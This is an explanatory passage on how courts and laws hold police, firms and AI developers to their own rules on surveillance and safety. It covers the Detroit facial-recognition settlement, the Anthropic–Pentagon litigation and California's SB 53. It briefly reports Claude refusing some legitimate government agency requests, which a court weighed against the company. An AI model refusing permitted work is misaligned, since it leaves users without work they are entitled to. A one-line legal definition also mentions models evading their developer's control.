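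Someone in his position also has to discover the breach and act quickly, because a claimant must normally seek judicial review within three months. People scanned by the cameras rarely know when officers compiled the list. A force can depart from its policy with justification, and it can replace the policy for the future. *Lumba* therefore protects people best against unannounced exceptions and secret rules, and does little to stop a force from openly relaxing its policy.

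### American agencies and their own manuals

American courts similarly require agencies to follow their own regulations. Joseph Accardi, an Italian immigrant, applied in 1948 to have his deportation suspended. Regulations gave the decision to the Board of Immigration Appeals, but he alleged that the Attorney General had circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" that included him before the Board ruled. In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court held that the Board had to use its own judgment as long as the regulations required it to. Accardi was entitled to a hearing on his claim that the Board had not done so, but he failed to prove the claim and lost in 1955.

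Unlike those regulations, a staff manual usually lacks the force of law. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Court nevertheless held a federal agency to procedures in its own manual, reasoning that agencies must follow their procedures when individuals' rights are at stake. Courts have not applied that idea consistently. Some agencies avoid it by writing that a policy creates no enforceable rights, as the Attorney General's guidelines for the FBI do. The *Accardi* principle applies to federal agencies, so it does not automatically cover a city police force's manual.

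The remedy is a further obstacle in surveillance cases. In the 1970s the manual of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, required agents to get approval from the Justice Department before secretly recording a conversation. Agents recorded Alfredo Caceres, a taxpayer suspected of trying to bribe an agent, at three meetings, two of them without that approval.

In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that prosecutors could use recordings IRS agents had made without the approval their agency's manual required. Neither the Constitution, as interpreted in *United States v. White*, nor any statute required that approval. Caceres had not relied on the manual, and the agents had acted in good faith. Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, argued that earlier cases had made the government obey rules that protect individuals, even when no statute required those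 rules.

If federal agents use a cell-site simulator without a warrant that the Fourth Amendment requires, a defendant can challenge the evidence. If the agents break only a departmental rule, courts will probably still admit the evidence under *Caceres*, and the consequences will be mainly internal, such as discipline or a critical audit.

### Negligence and the rules of a trade

People harmed by a deployer's failure to take reasonable care can also sue for negligence. A court can consider the deployer's internal rules and industry customs when it decides what reasonable care required, but neither is conclusive.

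The classic case on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugboats were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Weather broadcasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working radio that could receive them. The tugs' owner could argue that most tugs did not carry one. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, because radios were cheap and reliable and a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

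A shop that scans faces cannot defend itself just by showing that other shops are equally careless. Following an industry's voluntary code would help its defence, but a judge could still find the code's requirements too weak. This is one of the few ways to challenge a weak standard before a law replaces it.

Internal rules usually help the claimant more than custom does. If a shop requires two trained employees to check each alert and only one does so, the rule shows that the shop knew of the risk and thought the check was practical. But New York's highest court ruled in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005) that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care, and Virginia's courts generally exclude private rules from evidence.

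The type of harm is often a bigger obstacle. Negligence law mainly compensates physical injury and damage to property, and courts are reluctant to award money for humiliation alone. If staff wrongly accuse a shopper in public, she may have a better claim for defamation, or for false imprisonment if they held her. The deployer's breach of its own rule can still be useful evidence in those cases.

### The Detroit settlement

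Police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, on his front lawn in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters. They accused him of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The state police had run a blurred security picture through facial recognition software, which returned his old driving licence photo as a possible match. They warned in their report that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. Detroit officers put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen only the video of the theft. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

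Detroit had adopted a stricter policy on facial recognition in 2019, after the search but before the arrest. In 2023, with that policy in force, officers wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. Again, the software had produced a photo and a witness had picked it from a line-up. The human check failed, predictably, because the software searches for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness is likely to find the photo convincing. The police chief then announced tighter rules on line-ups.

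Williams had sued the city in 2021 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. Under the settlement of June 2024, in *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the city paid him $300,000 and accepted several duties:

- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result.
- They may not put a person in a photo line-up on the strength of that result alone, and need independent evidence that links the person to the crime.
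- They must train officers in the technology's limits, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- They must review all cases since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. During that time the police department cannot simply rewrite these conditions the way it could rewrite its manual, and Williams's lawyers can return to the judge if the department breaks them. The conditions thus became binding without a statute. The agreement also addressed a practical weakness in the earlier rules, which had treated a line-up as enough to confirm the software's suggestion.

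But the settlement binds only Detroit, and the court's supervision is due to end in mid-2028. The police can still run facial recognition searches. The terms reflect what one claimant could negotiate after a wrongful arrest that the city found hard to defend. People scanned by cameras without any visible consequence have much less leverage, since they usually have no large damages claim to trade for better rules.

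### Does enforcement teach organisations to promise less?

In *Caceres*, the Supreme Court majority feared that agencies would write fewer rules if judges excluded evidence whenever agents broke a voluntary one. The New York opera decision similarly avoids penalising a business for setting itself a high standard. A cautious lawyer might well advise a shop to publish nothing specific about its cameras, or a police force to replace "within two days" with "regularly".

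The incentive is real, but the cases here are only weak evidence of how strong it is. The Metropolitan Police showed no sign of fearing a lawsuit when it dropped its two-day pledge, and the difficulty of keeping the pledge is enough to explain the decision. Rite Aid's secrecy can be explained at least as easily by a fear of bad publicity, which is recorded in its own presentation. Companies still publish privacy policies after two decades of FTC cases, although this is partly because California has required websites to post them since 2004. Many of those policies are vague, as one would expect if the objection is right.

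One way to discourage silence is to hold deployers to a minimum standard whether or not they make promises. After Rite Aid, an American shop that promises nothing can still face a charge of unfairness if it takes no precautions, so a company that adopts sensible rules and follows them is safer than one with no rules. The incentive to stay silent remains strongest where the law sets no minimum, as with much American police surveillance that does not count as a search.

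Another response is to require deployers to make commitments. Under *Bridges*, a British police force needs clear, accessible rules before it can lawfully use live facial recognition, so it cannot avoid commitments by publishing nothing. Some statutes now require AI developers to write safety plans and follow them. Such a duty works only if someone can reject an empty plan, as the judges in *Bridges* did when they refused to treat a description of past deployments as a limit on future ones.

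The remedy matters too. Excluding evidence can free a guilty defendant, so judges have good reason to hesitate before doing it for every breach of a manual. An order to keep the promise, or to withdraw it openly and delete data collected under it, places little burden on a careful organisation. It is hardest on organisations that gained from a promise they did not keep, and the public loses least if those organisations stop making promises. Such an order would not help where the promise is vague, however. An American company that writes that it "may" share customers' photos has usually broken no promise when it shares them.

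## What happens when the supplier sets the conditions?

Detroit's police accepted new limits on facial recognition because a man they had wrongly arrested sued the city. A supplier can limit a police force or an army without going to court, by refusing to provide a system for certain uses. A deployer that writes its own rule presumably thinks it can work under it, and can usually rewrite it later. But a customer that doesn't want a supplier's rule has to bargain, break the rule, buy from a competitor or, if it is a government, put pressure on the supplier. In 2026 the US government put pressure on Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and two federal courts disagreed about whether that was lawful.

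### How suppliers limit their customers

A supplier can negotiate contract terms with a particular customer, or require all its customers to accept the same acceptable-use policy, a standard list of banned uses. Enforcing either one depends on the supplier finding out about breaches. Technical limits, such as leaving out a feature or training an AI model to refuse certain requests, don't depend on this, but they also block legitimate users. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. A supplier can also refuse to sell to a whole class of customers, which is easy to check but does not stop them from buying elsewhere.

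Anthropic uses several of these methods. It trains Claude to follow certain principles, monitors the commercial version for harmful use and has a usage policy. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that monitoring in the military's version, Claude Gov, cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot see what military users type, nor can it alter a model once the military has installed it. The usage policy for military work was therefore "a purely contractual limit".

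### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, raised no security concern about these bans at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

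That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. He also thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. If he was right about the law, a promise to follow it would not protect people from this surveillance.

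The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore largely about who should decide how the department could use Claude. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might tamper with government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both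 a danger to national security and essential to it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic under two separate statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts.

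On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked the government-wide ban and one of the designations. She wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

The challenge to the other designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three of its judges refused to suspend the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that they accepted Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they considered this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.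 MeriTalk reported that, as a result, Anthropic could not work on Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

### What the August judgment decided

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims without a trial, because the important facts were not in dispute. The most important claim was retaliation. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have acted the same way even without the speech.

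Lin found that Amodei's public statements about the limits of military AI were protected, even though they arose from a contract negotiation. The evidence of motive came largely from the government. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" when he announced the punishment. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with the company, complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in a four-page memo written to justify the designation.

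The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin was not persuaded. The two bans had been in place for two years, and nobody in the department had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

Lin also found that the government had broken procedural rules:

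- It gave Anthropic no warning and no chance to respond before imposing the ban, which violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process.
- The statute required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures. He stated that none were available, but the record contained no sign that anyone had looked for them.
- The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. Michael, who was still negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

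The lack of warning mattered because Anthropic could have corrected a basic error in Michael's memo. He had assumed that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin noted that the department tests each new model and decides when to install it.

She also held that the designation misused the statute, which deals with an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. In her view, openly demanding contract terms was not sabotage. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all dealings with the company.

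The judgment did not require the military to accept Anthropic's conditions. The department could stop buying Claude, and MeriTalk reported that it was moving ahead with its transition to other suppliers. Lin also did not decide whether a company's choice of permitted uses is itself protected speech, so it is unclear whether the First Amendment protects a supplier that refuses quietly. Such a supplier could still argue that hard bargaining is not sabotage, but it would have no public criticism on which to base a retaliation claim like the one Anthropic won.

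### Why the appeals court disagreed

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The courts were applying different statutes, but they also read the same events differently:

| Question | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
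| What kind of risk? | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Also the extraction of data or other manipulation |
| Did Anthropic pose it? | No, it had openly insisted on contract terms | Yes, the department had ample support for that conclusion |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a term that the department considered essential |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, the department gave prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

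The wider definition in the second statute explains part of the disagreement. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing a narrower action, Anthropic's exclusion from the department's own supply chain, while Lin's review included the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But neither difference fully explains why the judges disagreed about the government's motive.

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, gave weight to events that Lin thought minor. Claude had refused tasks from government users, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas military operation. Katsas concluded that the department could not be sure Claude would work as needed. Lin had noted that the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control involved the commercial version, and that the military dispute began with one executive's question to a software vendor. Amodei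 had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Katsas's concern is reasonable for refusals trained into a model, because users cannot always predict what the model will decline to do. It is weaker for the two disputed bans, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing against the military.

The government's broader argument is about accountability. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but not that it may become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". As a practical example, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception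 to one of the bans. That could be a serious problem in an emergency, and it is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a much weaker reason to tell contractors not to deal with Anthropic at all.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the ruling. CCIA, a technology trade association, also criticizes it, warning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of their position. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that American firms otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

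The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because the court has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and Axios expected the government to appeal against the August judgment too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's judgment blocks the wider ban.

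### Who should set the limits?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) supported Anthropic in court but thinks the company's August victory did little to address the larger problem. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) argues that Congress has failed to pass adequate privacy safeguards, so Americans' exposure to surveillance depends on private talks between military officials and an AI company. EFF also warns that Anthropic and its competitors might allow some surveillance under certain conditions.

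The events of February support EFF's point. Hours after the department cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". Either way, Anthropic's refusal could not limit what the military did with another company's model. A statute could limit the military's use of any company's model, and it would also answer Thayer's objection, because elected lawmakers would set the limit. Anthropic has kept both conditions, but neither has become law.

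### GEDmatch and the Florida warrant

GEDmatch is a website where people upload DNA test results to find relatives. After police used it to identify the Golden State Killer in 2018, the site told its users that investigators could search it in cases of murder and sexual assault. It then made an exception for Utah police investigating an attack on an elderly woman, which was neither a murder nor a sexual assault. Users and privacy advocates objected, and in May 2019 GEDmatch excluded everyone from police searches unless they opted in. By that autumn, fewer than 200,000 of its roughly 1.3 million users had opted in.

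The rule held for about two months. In July a detective in Orlando, Florida, investigating a series of decades-old rapes, persuaded a judge to sign a warrant for the whole database, including the data of people who had not opted in. GEDmatch complied within a day. A website's terms can stop police from using it as ordinary customers do, but they cannot override a court order. GEDmatch could have challenged the warrant, however. Ancestry, a much larger company, contested a Pennsylvania court's warrant for its DNA database and handed over nothing.

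Verogen, a company that makes forensic DNA equipment, bought GEDmatch in December 2019 and promised to fight future warrants. It kept the opt-in rule for violent crime, but in 2021 it allowed investigators to compare unidentified human remains with every profile on the site. Maryland passed a genealogy law that year with a similar consent rule, which requires sites used by police to seek their users' express consent. GEDmatch's voluntary rule had already given users little protection against the warrant in Florida.

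### The 2020 pauses on police facial recognition

In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, three large technology companies limited their facial recognition business within four days.

IBM stopped offering "general purpose" facial recognition under a commitment it made in 2020. The wording did not rule out other facial recognition work, and in 2023 the company won a contract worth about £54.7 million to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office, including a facial matching service for police and immigration officials. IBM said that the system was not for mass surveillance and that the contract was consistent with its commitment.

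Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for one year, to give Congress time to legislate. In 2021, with no law in place, it extended the ban indefinitely. In early 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to find things such as weapons in images. Amazon replied that its ban covered only police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations.

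**Microsoft** said it would not sell facial recognition technology to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights. It has kept this condition better than the other two have kept theirs. In 2024 it extended the ban, forbidding American police to use OpenAI's models for facial recognition through its cloud service. Congress had still not passed such a law by then, although Washington State had adopted some of Microsoft's earlier proposals.

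The pauses had little effect on police work, mainly because the police bought most of their facial recognition from other companies. Specialist suppliers such as Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia continued to sell it. Detroit's police were still using another company's software in 2023, when they wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff. Amazon and Microsoft had hoped that Congress would pass a law binding every supplier. Without one, the companies that paused gave up sales that their competitors could take.

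### Axon's ethics board

Axon is the leading supplier of body cameras to American police. In 2018 it set up an ethics board of outside experts, which advised in June 2019 that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. Axon agreed not to add it, but only for the time being. Because its cameras were so widely used, that decision kept the feature from many officers at once.

The board's influence did not last. In 2022 a majority of its members voted against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned. Axon paused the project and later set up a different advisory group.

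Axon's promise on facial recognition lasted three years longer than its ethics board. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watchlist of about 7,000 people. Up to 50 officers took part, but they received no alerts on the street, and staff reviewed the matches afterwards. Axon described the test as early research. Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the ethics board, objected that the company was going ahead without enough public debate or independent evidence that the technology worked. Axon ended the condition without being forced to by a court or customer, after the people best placed to object had left.

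### Flock Safety and the national search

Flock Safety's customers, mostly police forces and towns, control the data from their own number-plate cameras, but the company's software makes sharing easy. Through a nationwide search, an officer in one state can look for a car on thousands of other forces' cameras. In May 2025 it emerged that a sheriff's officer in Texas had used this search to look for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Some of the cameras were in Illinois, where the law forbids sharing such data for out-of-state abortion or immigration cases.

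Flock changed its rules that summer. It removed Illinois, California and Virginia, which all restrict sharing by law, from the nationwide search. It also added a filter to block searches whose stated reason was illegal in the state where the cameras were. In August its chief executive admitted that the company had been running trials with two federal agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Homeland Security Investigations. Earlier public statements had given a different impression. Flock paused the trials and later excluded federal agencies from statewide and nationwide searches, so they now need permission from each local force.

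Several of these conditions came from state law, though a voluntary rule usually comes first. Illinois legislators banned the searches, and Flock then built the ban into its software. Its filter can work faster than a prosecutor, but it depends on officers giving the true reason for a search, which Norfolk's officers had not always done.

The company's settings have also failed. In early 2026 police in Mountain View, California, switched off their Flock cameras after finding that outside agencies, including federal ones, had searched the city's data without its approval. The nationwide search had been active there for several months in 2024, although the city had not agreed to it. Mountain View could do this because it was the customer, but the drivers whose data the agencies had searched could not change a setting or cancel a contract. A local officer can also get around the restriction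 on federal access by running a search on a federal agent's behalf.

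## What has become of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments?

The companies that limited police facial recognition in 2020 each acted alone. In July 2023 the makers of large AI models began making safety promises together to governments, with no penalty for breaking them. Since January 2026 California has been able to fine a large AI developer for breaking its own published safety plan. In November the state sued OpenAI, though the title page of its complaint cites much older laws.

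### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on the models' abilities and limits. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

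Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured how well all 16 companies had done:

1. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. One, for example, was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats.
2. They gathered what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports.
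3. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its scores for individual companies fit 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models.

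These scores measure published evidence rather than compliance. Only one of the eight commitments promised public reports, and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements private, so some of the zeros may be unfair. Other scores are too generous. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that make no such products passed automatically. Meta's partnerships with child safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

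The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the promises better. Their scorers also disagreed on nearly a quarter of the answers, and a promise is too vague to enforce if two people with the same documents cannot agree whether a company has kept it.

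### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

The next set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Samsung and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover the most advanced AI models. Before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, each company was to publish a safety framework defining the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

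Some companies already had such a document. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both work in broadly the same way. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards before releasing it or, in some cases, before continuing to train it.

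Under the Seoul commitments, companies choose their own risk thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have crossed them. They also faced no penalty for missing the February 2025 deadline to publish a safety framework. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had only a draft by then and did not finish its framework until August.

### The European code of practice

The European Union instead passed binding duties first and offered a voluntary code as a way to meet them. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations.

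The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to much the same kind of framework as in the Seoul commitments. They can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until European technical standards replace it. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission by other means that it complies. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code.

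Signing the code does not give a company immunity. If the code turns out to require too little, the duty in the legislation prevails, as with the industry codes under European data protection law in the SCHUFA case. But signing has a concrete benefit, because the Commission must take account of a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

### How California made the frameworks binding

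California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Legislators used the frameworks that companies were already publishing and required each company to follow its own, rather than writing safety standards themselves.

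The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the Act, applies the central duty to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The duty works like this:

1. The company writes a framework that covers ten subjects. They include its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its security for model weights and the risks of using models internally.
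2. It publishes the framework on its website. It can black out trade secrets and security details, but it has to explain the kind of information it has removed.
3. It must "write, implement, comply with" the framework.
4. It reviews the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
5. If it breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

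The deception law used against Everalbum covers a broken promise only if it was likely to mislead customers. Under SB 53, a company breaks the law by breaching its own framework. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It excuses such statements if they were reasonable and made in good faith, but it does not excuse a breach of the framework on those grounds.

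The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

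Some of the White House commitments are recognisable in SB 53, and others have disappeared:

| White House commitment, 2023 | Nearest duty in SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Test models internally and with outside experts | Describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk and uses third parties, follow that description, and publish summaries of the results |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Report critical safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks of internal use; no duty to tell competitors |
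| Protect model weights | Describe security practices for unreleased weights and follow them |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | No such duty, though the Act protects some employees who report dangers |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | None |
| Report capabilities, limits and proper uses | Publish each new model's intended uses and restrictions |
| Research risks to society | None |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | None |

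AI companies' commitments to report and disclose have become fully binding in law, but their safety thresholds are only partly binding, because a company must follow its safety framework though it can rewrite that framework.

SB 53 also sets no minimum level of safety. A framework that left out one of the ten subjects would break the law, but the attorney general could not easily object to one that covered all ten with weak thresholds. The English judges in *Bridges* could strike down a police policy because it left officers too much discretion, but SB 53 gives nobody a comparable power to reject a framework for being too loose. The penalty is also modest, at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation even for the smallest company that must publish a framework.

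New York adopted almost the same design in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but complained in an accompanying memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She and the legislature had already agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

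New York's RAISE Act copies parts of California's law, but it will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, rather than 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will also be able to write further rules. New York could use that office to add reporting requirements without a new Act, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

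| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding Act, voluntary code | Binding | Binding |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Models covered | Systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Framework | Signatories with such models write one and give it to the EU's AI Office | Companies with revenue above $500 million publish one and must follow it | Same as California |
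| Incident reports | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, with a 24-hour warning to the authorities if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcer | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general |

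The EU's penalties are far larger than California's. A company with $10 billion in turnover could face a European fine of $300 million, equal to 300 maximum penalties in California. Companies would also find it harder to escape the European duty by rewriting their frameworks, because the Act itself requires them to reduce systemic risks.

### When a company rewrites its framework

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Its 2023 policy had committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. On 24 February 2026, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum over the separate limits on military use, the company published a third version that dropped this unconditional pledge. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from stricter ones it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The company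 also promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it hoped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping while others continued would not have helped anyone. *Time* reported that the company would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

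Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen an early draft. He welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but took the change as a sign that methods for controlling the risks were not keeping up with the technology. He also worried that if there were no firm thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

The facial recognition pauses of 2020 give Kaplan's argument some support, because police kept buying from other suppliers. But the same argument could have been made in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, which is also when competitors are most likely to press ahead. Anthropic had hoped that others would adopt similar limits and that laws would follow. The laws that followed required companies to follow their own frameworks but did not require those frameworks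 to include a pause.

OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a less visible edit that removed a requirement to test specially adapted versions of OpenAI's models.

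SB 53 allows both kinds of revision, but companies must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can then enforce only the new text against later conduct. Any weakening is therefore public, as it was when successive Attorneys General loosened the FBI's guidelines. The main gain is that a company can no longer ignore its framework while it is in force.

### The first claim under SB 53

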